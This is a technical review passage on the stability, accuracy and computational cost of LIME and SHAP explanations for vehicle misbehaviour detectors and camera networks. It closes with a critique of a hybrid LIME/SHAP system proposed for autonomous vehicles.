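SHAP's advantage over LIME on descriptive accuracy is smaller than it looks. After the researchers removed the top four of VeReMi's six features, every model's accuracy fell to about 0.68 with SHAP's ranking. With LIME's ranking, accuracy fell to 0.67 for every model except the random forest, which stayed at 0.75. A model that labels every VeReMi sample normal is right 67% of the time, so removing four features by either ranking had erased nearly everything the models had learned. At that point, SHAP's advantage came from the random forest alone.

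SHAP's explanations can evidently be short and repeatable even when the detector is useless. On VeReMi, the support vector machine seems to have learned nothing. Its accuracy was 0.67 and its recall 1.00, which is what a model gets by giving every sample the majority label. Removing features did not change its accuracy, as expected if it had learned nothing. Yet SHAP had its highest sparsity score, 0.95, and perfect stability on this model. On Sensor, the neural network was right only about half the time, and SHAP's rankings for it were also perfectly stable.

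The stability scores also need a comparison with chance. Two random picks of three features out of six share half their features on average, so a method that ranked VeReMi's features at random would score 0.5 by the formula above. LIME's 0.56 is barely better than that. However, the published scores come in whole thirds, which suggests they may count only the features common to all three runs. In that case chance would give 0.25, and LIME's score would be further above it.

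SHAP's scores are also puzzling, but because they are lower than they should be. Six features form only 64 sets and ten features form 1,024, few enough for KernelSHAP to evaluate them all. If it did, any variation would have to come from outside the calculation, such as from the background data or the trained model. We can't tell from the scores which of these changed.

Completeness is the weakest of the six measures. On VeReMi, varying five of the six features across their whole range would flip many predictions whichever five the researchers chose. They could have measured how many by also varying randomly chosen features as a control.

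The rankings may still be informative. SHAP ranked the vehicle's x-coordinate first for every VeReMi model except AdaBoost. A coordinate on one simulated map is an unlikely sign of misbehaviour, so the detectors may have partly memorised where the attackers were. An engineer could check this by testing the detectors on a different map.

### Random sampling between runs

An explanation can change because of different random samples, different settings, a slightly different input, or a different encoding of the same feature. A single stability score often mixes these causes.

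Random sampling is the simplest cause. LIME's copies are normally random, and so are KernelSHAP's unless it evaluates every set of features.

Suppose LIME explains why a detector gave a vehicle a high anomaly score. With a very wide kernel, a feature's attribution is roughly the average score of the copies that keep it minus the average score of the copies that replace it. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and each group contains half of the $n$ copies, the attribution has a standard error of

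$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n/2}+\frac{s^2}{n/2}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $s=0.3$ and 1,000 copies, the error is about 0.019. If the true attributions are 0.05 for speed and 0.04 for the gap to the vehicle ahead, LIME will rank the gap above speed in about 35% of runs, and two runs will disagree about the order 46% of the time. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so reducing the wrong order to 5% of runs takes about 20,000 copies. If the true attributions were 0.30 and 0.04, 1,000 copies would be plenty.

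Researchers measure this kind of stability in several ways. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images, uses the average rank correlation over all pairs of $R$ runs,

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho_s\bigl(\xi^{(a)},\xi^{(b)}\bigr),$$

where $\xi^{(a)}$ is the list of attributions from run $a$. The correlation $\rho_s$ is 1 if two runs rank the features identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) instead looks at how far apart two features' attributions lie over repeated runs. In the example above, speed and gap overlap heavily, so their order is unreliable. That study usually got dependable results from few runs, though with only five runs it overestimated the separation on one dataset. Nazat and colleagues used three.

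In most recent measurements, SHAP is more stable than LIME. On two of the datasets in the separability study, SHAP's attributions were almost identical from run to run. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports that LIME's stability depends heavily on the type of classifier, while SHAP's is more consistent. The datasets where LIME was stable with one classifier were often not those where it was stable with the other (the correlation was only about 0.43).

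Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran both methods repeatedly on a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs. But some of SHAP's stability came from using more computation. Each SHAP explanation used 1,500 sets of features with 40 background rows for each, or 60,000 combinations, while LIME used 5,000 copies.

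SHAP can also be unstable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a lending example in which two runs on the same model produced substantially different explanations for the same confident rejection. It also warns that measures based on attribution size can suggest stability even when the top-ranked features change. When attributions are close in value, tiny changes are enough to reorder them.

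### Settings

Changing the settings can change an explanation even when nothing is random. In the earlier braking example, LIME used every possible scene, but the red light's attribution fell from 1/2 to 1/11 as the kernel narrowed. Rerunning LIME with the same kernel would not reveal this, because every run would give the same attribution.

The kernel width also affects the sampling error. When copies have unequal weights $w$, they carry about as much information as a smaller number of equally weighted ones,

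$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

Suppose an input has ten features, as in the Sensor dataset, and LIME switches each one off with probability 1/2. If each removal halves a copy's weight, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 350 equally weighted ones. If each removal divides the weight by ten, they are equivalent to about 6. Narrowing the kernel to get a more local explanation therefore also makes the explanation much noisier. OptiLIME, one of the many LIME variants that Knab and colleagues review, automatically chooses a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity.

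The most important setting for SHAP is the background data, the recorded inputs that fill in for absent features. The attributions have to add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 40 random rows has a standard error of about 0.05. Drawing 40 new rows would then typically shift the sum of the attributions by that much, which is as large as the attribution for speed in the example above.

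Using the same background rows in every run removes this variation but keeps any error those rows contain. A common shortcut is to replace the recorded rows with a few cluster centres from the K-means algorithm. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that this reduces the differences between runs but can produce explanations that differ sharply from those based on the full data.

Patel avoided K-means because averaging numerical codes for occupations produces a code that matches no occupation. The Sensor dataset has a lane feature with values from 1 to 3, and K-means could similarly put a cluster centre in lane 1.7. SHAP would then compare every vehicle with one that cannot exist, and it would do so in the same way each time.

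### Small changes in the input

Because sensors are noisy, an engineer would like nearly identical readings to get nearly identical explanations, though this isn't always reasonable. If a detector flags any speed above 90 mph, readings of 89.9 and 90.1 mph get different labels even though they differ by less than a typical measurement error, and a faithful explanation has to reflect the different labels.

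LIME's explanations can jump even when the detector's output has not changed. Its software for tabular data divides each continuous feature into ranges (four by default), and a reading that crosses into another range gives LIME a different feature to explain.

Two recent studies reached opposite conclusions about which method is more stable. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added random noise of about 3% to the numerical inputs of models for customer loss, credit risk and staff turnover. They scored stability as 1 minus the average change in the attributions relative to their original size, giving more weight to the highest-ranked features. SHAP scored between 0.81 and 0.97 and LIME between 0.52 and 0.83. SHAP scored higher than LIME for all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

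The researchers used only models built from decision trees, which let them compute SHAP values exactly, but LIME still had to sample. LIME's lower scores therefore reflect both its response to the noise and the variation it would have shown even on unchanged inputs.

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks on five datasets. They moved each input slightly towards typical examples nearby, kept only the altered inputs that got the same label, and computed the rank correlation between the old and new attributions.

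| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Both methods scored badly for stability, and SHAP scored worse than LIME on every dataset. Vascotto and colleagues left both out of their main analysis for this reason. DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network's layers, was far more stable on the same networks. The networks' behaviour is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores, although a method can also be stable because it misses real changes.

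The two studies used different models, altered the inputs differently, and calculated SHAP and measured stability in different ways. A plain rank correlation counts a swap between two unimportant features as much as one between the top two, whereas Văduva and colleagues' score gives it little weight. The choice of measure can change the result, as they show by applying a stricter one to the same SHAP values. This stricter measure is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the boosted-tree model CatBoost scored 0.92 on their own measure and 0.31 on the stricter one. For random forests the two scores were much closer, 0.93 and 0.84.

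Stability depends partly on the model being explained, not just on the explanation method. For random forests, Văduva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the stability of the explanations and the stability of the predictions. For the three boosted-tree models it was only 0.33 to 0.44, so the reasons given for a prediction often changed when the prediction did not. Training data also mattered. Adding artificial examples of the rarer class lowered the score of one model, LightGBM, from 0.94 to 0.70 on the staff data.

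Neither result is a safe general rule for vehicle detectors. SHAP is probably more stable than LIME for a random forest whose Shapley values can be calculated exactly. For a neural network, someone would have to measure which method is more stable.

### A different encoding of the same feature

The same information can reach a model in different forms. VeReMi gives a vehicle's speed along each axis. A car driving at 20 m/s along the x-axis has speeds of 20 and 0 m/s, and after a 45-degree turn it has 14.1 and 14.1. An engineer could supply the car's overall speed and heading instead. But the attributions would then refer to different features, and there is no simple way to convert one set of attributions into the other.

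Rounding a feature is a milder change, and Patel's study isolates its effect. Patel trained the income model once and did not change it afterwards. Patel divided ages into three, five or ten bins and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before giving it to the model. With three bins of equal width, for example, every age under 41.3 became 29.2. Patel then explained the same 120 predictions with each version of the ages and compared how much age's attribution changed with how much it changed when Patel reran the method.

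Rounding changed SHAP's attribution for age by 2.4 to 59 times its run-to-run variation across the six versions. LIME's attribution changed by more than its run-to-run variation in only two versions. In the other four, the change was no larger than the difference a user would see between two runs. Patel used the same random copies before and after rounding, so the comparison shows only that the effect was small relative to LIME's noise, not that there was none.

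Patel gives a reason not to conclude that LIME is more robust. Its attributions may have moved less because it missed a real change in how much age contributed. For KernelSHAP, rounding the ages is mathematically identical to explaining the original model for a person with the rounded age, against background people with rounded ages. If the model treats a 40-year-old as 29, the contribution of age really may have changed. LIME fits a straight line to the original ages, which smooths over the steps that rounding creates.

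The feature rankings hardly changed for either method. The median overlap of the top three features was 100% in every version, and the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. Someone who looked only at which features mattered most would have missed the changes in the sizes of the attributions, which could have led to a different conclusion. In the lending example, the top features themselves changed, so it makes sense to report both the ranking and the sizes.

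Checking the model's predictions would not have revealed the problem either. Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but 45% to 94% of people, depending on the version, had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age and no change in predicted class.

### What the remedies stabilise

The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random draws. Every run then gives the same explanation, but that explanation is no more accurate than before. In the example with speed and gap, the chosen seed would have a 35% chance of producing the wrong order, and if it did, every run would repeat the error.

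Using more samples reduces the error but takes more computing time. When there are few features, SHAP can evaluate every set of them, which removes this source of variation. The detectors in Nazat and colleagues' study have few enough features for this, but a camera image with 60 superpixels has too many.

S-LIME estimates how many copies LIME needs before its choice of features becomes reliable. In the example, it would use many more than 1,000 copies because speed and gap are so close. It would stop much sooner if one feature clearly dominated. S-LIME makes feature selection more repeatable for the kernel and baseline that the user has already chosen.

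GLIME draws its copies from a local distribution around the input, whereas standard LIME draws many distant copies and then gives them almost no weight. When each removal divides the weight by ten, GLIME can estimate the same local explanation by keeping each feature with probability 10/11 and weighting all copies equally. All 1,000 copies then contribute fully, whereas LIME's weighting made them equivalent to about 6 equally weighted copies. Each feature is still absent from about 90 of the 1,000. GLIME therefore helps most with narrow kernels, where LIME's noise is worst, but the user still has to choose how narrow the kernel should be.

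BayLIME replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which can combine the copies with prior knowledge about the attributions. This makes the result more stable because the prior stays the same from run to run. If the prior for speed counts as much as 1,000 copies, the result is the average of the prior value and LIME's estimate, and the sampling error halves from 0.019 to about 0.01. A good prior improves the explanation. But if the prior value is 0 and the true attribution is 0.05, BayLIME's results will average around 0.025, making them more consistent than LIME's but less accurate.

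BayesSHAP applies similar statistics to KernelSHAP's regression and gives each attribution a range of plausible values. Users can see from the ranges that attributions of 0.05 and 0.04 are too close to rank, which they couldn't see from single numbers, although the ranges don't by themselves make the attributions more stable. The range covers only the error from sampling, so it can be very narrow around a value that depends on a poor choice of background data.

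These methods deal with random sampling. Testing the effects of settings, inputs and encodings requires varying them on purpose. An engineer could explain the same alert with several reasonable backgrounds, with readings altered by the sensor's known error, and with both versions of the speed features. Patel recommends comparing any resulting change in the explanation with the variation from rerunning the method unchanged, which takes only a few more runs.

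Even an explanation that passes all these tests can be wrong. Patel points out that a method that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable. More samples bring LIME closer to the best linear model under its weighting, but not to the detector's actual rule. In the braking example, LIME's coefficients had no sampling error and still did not distinguish the OR rule from a model that adds up the signals.

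## What it costs to explain one camera frame

Most remedies for unstable explanations need more samples, and every sample requires another run of the model, or model call. Calls are fast for a detector with six inputs, but a camera network is slower and its frames contain many more features. Suppose a frame has 50 superpixels, one call takes 20 milliseconds, and the car is travelling at 30 metres a second.

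The speed controller has seven inputs, so computing its exact Shapley values takes only $2^7=128$ sets of features. The frame's 50 superpixels form $2^{50}$ sets, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Running the network on each of them in turn would take about 713,000 years, so KernelSHAP has to use a sample of the sets.

### How many calls the standard software makes

The standard LIME software makes 1,000 altered copies of an image, or 5,000 of a table row, according to its documentation. The R version on CRAN also makes 1,000 copies by default and divides images into 50 superpixels. KernelSHAP's default number of copies is twice the number of features plus 2,048, according to the SHAP documentation, which comes to 2,148 for this frame. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation gives the same formula for another version of the software and encourages users to try other numbers.

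| Explanation of one frame | Model calls | Time, one call after another | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding each of 10 objects in turn | 11 | 0.22 s | 7 m |
| LIME, default | 1,000 | 20 s | 600 m |
| Exact Shapley values for 10 objects | 1,024 | 20 s | 614 m |
| KernelSHAP, default, 50 superpixels | 2,148 | 43 s | 1,289 m |

The KernelSHAP row is based on replacing the hidden superpixels with a single fill colour. With ten background images instead, the network would process ten versions of each copy, or 21,480 images.

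The default of 2,148 is enough to cover all 100 sets that keep or hide exactly one superpixel, but not all 2,450 sets that keep or hide exactly two. It covers an even smaller share of the sets that keep or hide larger groups. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP software has kept only ten features by default. The other 40 superpixels get an attribution of zero even if they affect the output. The attributions must still add up to the same total, so those of the remaining ten change to make up the difference. Someone who wants a score for every superpixel has to change this setting.

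### What batching changes

A graphics processor can run a network on several images at once. LIME's image software sends copies to the network in batches of ten by default. How much time this saves depends on how much of the 20 milliseconds is a fixed cost, such as starting the calculation, and how much is work on the image itself. If the fixed part is $a$ and the work per image is $c$, then $n$ copies in batches of $b$ take

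$$\frac{n}{b}\,(a+bc)=\frac{na}{b}+nc .$$

Suppose $a$ is 15 milliseconds and $c$ is 5. Processing LIME's 1,000 copies in batches of ten then takes 6.5 seconds, during which the car travels 195 metres. Batches of 100 reduce this to 5.2 seconds and 155 metres. Even larger batches hardly help, because the work on the images still takes 5 seconds. If one image already keeps the whole processor busy, $a$ is close to zero and batching saves almost nothing.

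Larger batches also need more memory, and in a moving car the explanation would compete for the processor with the network that is driving.

### Why half the error costs four times the calls

The random errors of individual copies partly cancel, so sampling error shrinks, but only with the square root of the number of copies. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, which raises LIME's time from 20 seconds to 80. Cutting it to a quarter takes sixteen times as many, or over five minutes.

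Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, proved a similar relationship for a modified KernelSHAP. With $M$ features, a number of calls on the order of $M\log M+M/\epsilon$ gives estimates $\tilde\phi$ that, with high probability, satisfy

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2 .$$

Once the number of calls is well above the first term, dividing $\epsilon$ by four takes about four times as many calls. Because $\epsilon$ refers to the squared error, this halves the typical error.

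The factor $\gamma$ measures how badly the best linear model fits the network's outputs. It is zero if each superpixel adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, and larger if superpixels interact strongly. Equally accurate attributions for two networks can therefore take very different numbers of calls, even with the same number of superpixels.

### When exact values are within reach

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. #P-hard problems, which involve counting solutions, are at least as difficult.

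*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) showed that for independent features, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. It is at least as hard because SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output, so anyone who has the values can work out the average. Computing that average is intractable even for logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

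*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to more models and baselines. With a fixed baseline or marginal sampling, exact values take polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and groups of trees whose numerical outputs are added together. With conditional sampling from recorded data, computing them for the same models is NP-hard. Exact values are also hard to compute for groups of trees that vote on a class, even with a fixed baseline. Summed trees are easier because the additivity axiom lets an algorithm handle each tree separately, and the axiom doesn't apply to majority votes.

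Computing exact SHAP values is NP-hard for neural networks too, even with a fixed baseline, so no fast general method exists for a camera network unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. Exact values can still be computed for a few features, because seven features form only 128 sets, however complicated the network is. The hardness result also does not rule out good estimates, although Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed percentage of the true value is NP-hard as well.

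### TreeSHAP

For decision trees, TreeSHAP goes through the leaves instead of the feature sets. A tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which holds the output. Only the features tested on the path to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it, so the algorithm can calculate each leaf's contribution in turn. The work grows in proportion to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth.

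In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), TreeSHAP took 0.11 to 0.26 seconds across three datasets, while a sampling method took between 12 seconds and 186 minutes for the same tree models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), TreeSHAP gave identical values in ten runs on the same input, while KernelSHAP's values varied slightly.

Large forests can still be slow to explain. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) reports 3.44 seconds per explanation for 200 trees with a maximum depth of 20. Yang's *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) made TreeSHAP 1.5 times faster, or 2.5 times faster with slightly more memory. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports running 15 to 30 times faster than both TreeSHAP and Yang's versions. It also reports a numerical problem in *Linear TreeShap* (2022), an algorithm whose computation grows with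 tree depth rather than depth squared. On trees with 10,000 leaves, the sum of that algorithm's attributions missed the correct total by about 10.

TreeSHAP would suit the tree-based models that detect misbehaving vehicles. It can't be applied directly to a neural network that processes camera images, though some of the best new estimators use it indirectly.

### Choosing the feature sets more carefully

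Paired sampling is a simple way to get more from each call. Whenever KernelSHAP draws a set $S$, it also draws the complement $\bar S$, which keeps exactly the superpixels that $S$ hides. To see why this helps, split the output into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2}.$$

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* shows that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and that pairing separates it from the even part, which then no longer disturbs the estimate. The three earlier braking rules, for example, differ only when exactly one signal is present. In those cases the complement also has exactly one signal, so the odd part is zero under all three rules. The rules therefore differ only in the even part, which is why SHAP gave all three the same values.

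Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with pairing gives the same estimates as a regression that also has a term for every pair of features, provided there are enough samples to fit those terms. For 50 superpixels, pairing gives the effect of 1,225 extra terms with no extra computation. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the squared error of their estimator by a factor of about four or more. Achieving that without pairing would take about four times as many model calls.

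Pairing doesn't always help, because the two copies in a pair are not independent, so the same number of copies gives half as many independent draws. *Adalina* (2026) derives the exact condition under which pairing lowers the error for one family of estimators. The standard SHAP software already uses pairing, so its users would gain nothing by adding it.

Leverage-score sampling changes how many superpixels the copies keep. KernelSHAP samples nearly empty and nearly complete frames more often than others. With 50 superpixels, about 23% of its random draws would keep or hide exactly one. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP makes every number of kept superpixels equally likely, so only 4% of draws keep or hide exactly one. It then adjusts the weights so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values. On eight datasets, its squared error was about half that of the standard SHAP software.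 If the same held for camera frames, about half as many calls to the driving model would give the same accuracy.

The newest estimators replace KernelSHAP's linear model with a more flexible one. One approach fits decision trees to the sampled outputs and runs TreeSHAP on those trees. This is fast, but it gives Shapley values for the trees, which may differ from the network's no matter how many copies of the frame the trees learn from. RegressionMSR adds a correction for the difference. OddSHAP, introduced in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, uses trees to find important interactions and includes them in a regression on the odd part.

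The table gives mean squared errors from that paper, in units of $10^{-5}$, with roughly 100 calls per feature.

| Estimator | Image network, 16 patches | Tree model, 60 features |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 12 | 13 |
| Trees, no correction | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| RegressionMSR | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 0.16 |

Results on tree models are a poor guide to camera networks. OddSHAP has a much lower error than RegressionMSR on the tree model, but the two are level on the image network. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more features did very well on most of the tree models but badly on the image network, where its error was 53 in the same units. Such interactions evidently matter more in neural networks.

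For 50 superpixels, 100 calls per feature means 5,000 calls, or 100 seconds at 20 milliseconds each. With fewer than 500 calls, OddSHAP falls back on the uncorrected trees. The image tests in this paper and in *PolySHAP* use at most 16 patches, for which exact values take 65,536 calls. Nobody could compute exact values for 50 superpixels in a typical camera network, so the accuracy of the estimates at that size has to be extrapolated from smaller tests.

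### Training a network to explain

All these estimators start from scratch on each frame. Musco and Witter cite other methods that reuse information from one input to explain the next, including FastSHAP (Jethani and colleagues, 2022). FastSHAP trains a second network to output all the attributions in a single pass. Training minimises KernelSHAP's weighted squared error over many inputs and random feature sets, so it doesn't need exact Shapley values as training targets. FastSVERL, mentioned earlier for learned agents, works similarly.

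If training takes ten million calls to the camera network at 20 milliseconds each, those calls take about 56 hours. With its default settings, KernelSHAP would make the same number of calls to explain about 4,700 frames, which is less than eight minutes of driving at ten frames a second. Training would therefore soon save computing time for a developer who wants to explain every frame, but not for an investigator with one crash to study.

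A trained explainer gives the same answer each time, so more calls for one frame won't reduce its error as they do with KernelSHAP. Its answers are likely to be least reliable for scenes unlike its training data, and those may be the scenes that most need explaining. The developer also has to retrain it whenever the driving network changes. Because superpixels vary in number and position between frames, a fixed grid of patches suits a trained explainer better.

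### Using fewer features

If the features are ten objects instead of 50 superpixels, computing exact SHAP values takes about as many model calls as LIME makes by default, and the values have no sampling error. The R version of kernelshap returns exact values by default for up to eight features, according to its *Kernel SHAP* documentation.

Larger features lose detail and can also change how credit is divided. The shape detector from the first section responded only when three superpixels were all visible, so each had a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them are merged, the two remaining features each get 1/2, so the merged feature gets less than the 2/3 its parts had in total. A pedestrian represented by one feature may therefore get a lower score than the same pedestrian would get in total if divided into several superpixels.

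### When LIME is faster

LIME is commonly described as faster than SHAP, and measurements often support this. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds on average, or 90 seconds for the more accurate models, while LIME took about 0.1 seconds. Nazat and colleagues found some exceptions among their vehicle detectors. SHAP was faster for the support vector machine on VeReMi, and for some other models when there were few samples to explain.

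SHAP is usually slower than LIME, but its TreeSHAP variant is faster. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) timed LIME and TreeSHAP on XGBoost, a popular tree model, and found that LIME took considerably longer. The gap widened with more samples and more features.

Speed also depends on the software. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes a version of LIME that ran 1.8 to 3.7 times faster than the official one on the same models and data. A small speed difference between LIME and SHAP in one study could therefore come from how they were programmed.

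Fumagalli and colleagues observe that model calls usually account for most of the computation. For a camera network, this suggests that LIME and KernelSHAP would take about the same time with the same number of copies of the frame. LIME is faster by default mainly because it makes fewer copies. For the seven-input speed controller, exact SHAP values with a fixed baseline take 128 model calls, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. With 200 background rows, SHAP needs about 25,600 calls, which is more than LIME.

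A fair comparison would also hold accuracy constant. In Patel's study, SHAP was more stable than LIME but used twelve times as many evaluations. Since the two methods estimate different quantities, one could increase each method's sample size until repeated runs agree on the top few features, then compare the times. None of the timings above were measured this way.

### During the drive or afterwards

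A car that used KernelSHAP's default settings to explain ten frames a second would need 21,480 model calls a second, compared with ten for driving. Even with the batching assumed earlier, explaining each second of driving would take at least 107 seconds of computing. At 20 milliseconds per call, only five calls fit between two frames, which is too few to hide ten objects one at a time.

An explanation that arrives after the car has travelled 600 metres can still be correct if the car stored the frame, because the calculation uses that frame. How much delay is acceptable depends on the use. Nazat and colleagues call real-time explanation the ideal for intrusion detection, because an analyst may need to intervene during an attack. A passenger who asks why the car has just braked can probably wait a few seconds.

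An investigator might want to explain the ten seconds before a crash, or 100 frames. With its default settings, KernelSHAP would take about 72 minutes on one processor. With 100,000 calls per frame, it would take 56 hours, but the sampling error would be roughly seven times smaller. Several processors could share the work because frames can be explained independently. The investigator would need the exact frames and the version of the network that was driving, so the car or its manufacturer must have saved both.

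Developers can also wait for explanations. With KernelSHAP's default settings, explaining 10,000 test frames would take five days on one processor, or about an hour and a quarter on 100.

A car could also explain only selected events, such as hard braking. With one event every ten minutes, it would have ample time for 2,148 model calls between events. Without batching, however, each explanation would arrive 43 seconds after the event, when the car would have travelled nearly 1.3 kilometres and it would be too late to affect the decision.

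## A system that mixes LIME and SHAP on board a vehicle

With default settings, LIME makes fewer model calls than KernelSHAP, while SHAP's attributions add up to the change in the model's output. Combining the methods might provide both advantages. In *A Novel Hybrid XAI Solution for Autonomous Vehicles* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), Tahir, Alayed and colleagues (2024) designed a combined system for a small computer inside a car. They report that its explanations are more accurate than LIME's and take less time than SHAP's.

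The researchers tried the system on three networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are widely used image networks with 18 and 50 layers, and SegNet is built for segmentation. In this study, all three did segmentation, giving every pixel a class such as road or vehicle. The researchers trained them on KITTI, a public set of street scenes recorded from a car, and tested them on a fifth of its images and on their own recordings from Melbourne. The hardware was a Jetson Nano, a small, low-power NVIDIA computer.

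### How the hybrid scores features

Tahir and colleagues describe LIME as cheap but less accurate and SHAP as more accurate but expensive. Their algorithm therefore uses LIME to find the features worth a closer look, and SHAP to examine only those:

1. LIME gives every feature a score.
2. The algorithm selects the $k$ features with the highest scores.
3. It computes a SHAP value for each of these and mixes it with the LIME score.
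4. All other features keep their LIME scores.

The resulting hybrid attribution is

$$\phi_i^{\text{hybrid}}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\phi_i^{\text{LIME}}+(1-\alpha)\,\phi_i^{\text{SHAP}} & \text{if feature } i \text{ is among the top } k,\\[2pt] \phi_i^{\text{LIME}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers intend it to vary with the required accuracy and the available computing power. If the car runs several networks, the algorithm also averages each feature's score across them.

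The paper gives no values for $\alpha$ and $k$. It also doesn't specify the SHAP algorithm, the baseline, or the single number being explained, although a segmentation network outputs a class for every pixel. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, because attributions have meaning only relative to choices like the baseline. A hybrid needs to report these choices for both methods. Suppose SHAP's baseline in the braking example is a scene in which the light is already red. Both SHAP values are then zero, and averaging them with LIME's 1/3 gives 1/6, which can't be interpreted as either a LIME or a SHAP attribution.

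### The braking rule under the hybrid

In the braking example, the model brakes if the car ahead brakes or the light is red, and both are true in the scene. The table mixes the earlier LIME and SHAP scores with $\alpha=1/2$.

| Method | One signal | The other signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hybrid, $k=2$ | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/6 |
| Hybrid, $k=1$ | 5/12 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

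With $k=2$, the scores add up to 5/6 although the output rose from 0 to 1, so the hybrid loses SHAP's distinguishing property that the scores add up to the change in output. With $k=1$, the two signals get different scores although they are interchangeable. Which one scores higher depends on something irrelevant, such as LIME's random copies or the order of the features in a list.

Mixing only some of the scores can also change the ranking. Suppose three features have LIME scores of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 and SHAP values of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, so both methods rank them in the same order. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$, only the top feature's score is mixed. It falls to 0.25, which moves that feature to last place.

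SHAP also can't correct the score of a feature that LIME ranks too low to be selected. Suppose a car's braking is 0.9 if either of two signals is present, plus 0.1 if the road is wet. Both signals are present and the road is wet. With the narrow kernel from the earlier example, which divides a copy's weight by ten for each removal, LIME gives each signal about 0.08 and the wet road 0.10. With $k=1$, the algorithm therefore selects the wet road, whose SHAP value is also 0.10. The signals keep their LIME scores of 0.08, although their SHAP values would have been 0.45 each, so the wet road looks like the main reason for braking.

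Even if every feature gets a mixed score, a user can infer less from it than from separate LIME and SHAP scores. For example, a model could brake at 1/6 with no signals and add 5/12 for each one. Like the OR rule, it would brake fully in this scene. LIME and SHAP would both give each signal 5/12, so its hybrid scores would match the OR rule's. But without the red light, this model would brake at only 7/12, while the OR rule would still brake fully. A user who had the LIME and SHAP scores separately could tell the two models apart.

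### Does SHAP for a few features cost less?

The case for the hybrid rests on a saving in computation. Tahir and colleagues write its cost for $m$ features as

$$T_{\text{hybrid}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}T_{\text{LIME}}(f_i)+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k}\bigl(T_{\text{SHAP}}(f_i)-T_{\text{LIME}}(f_i)\bigr).$$

The subtraction leaves out the LIME scores for the top $k$ features, but the algorithm has to compute LIME scores for all features before it can find the top $k$. Without the subtraction, the hybrid takes as much computation as running LIME on all features and SHAP on $k$ of them.

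A bigger problem is that the formula assigns a separate amount of computation to each feature. LIME and KernelSHAP each obtain all their coefficients from a single regression. With ten objects, calculating the exact Shapley value of just one requires the model's outputs for all 1,024 sets, and the other nine values follow from those same outputs without another model call. Computing SHAP for only the top three objects would therefore save no model calls.

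Some other ways of computing SHAP need less computation when only a few features need values. Permutation sampling adds the features one by one in a random order and records how the output changes. For a frame with 50 superpixels, each order takes 51 model calls if every superpixel needs a value. If only five do, the algorithm needs just the outputs before and after each of those five is added, which takes at most ten calls. That would save about 80% of the calls, not counting those the LIME step adds.

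Another option is to calculate SHAP values for the five selected superpixels while leaving the other 45 unchanged. This takes only $2^5=32$ calls, but the values can differ from those calculated over all 50 superpixels. In the braking example with $k=1$, the red light's Shapley value is 1/2, but this method would give it 0 if the car ahead is held as braking and 1 if it is held as not braking.

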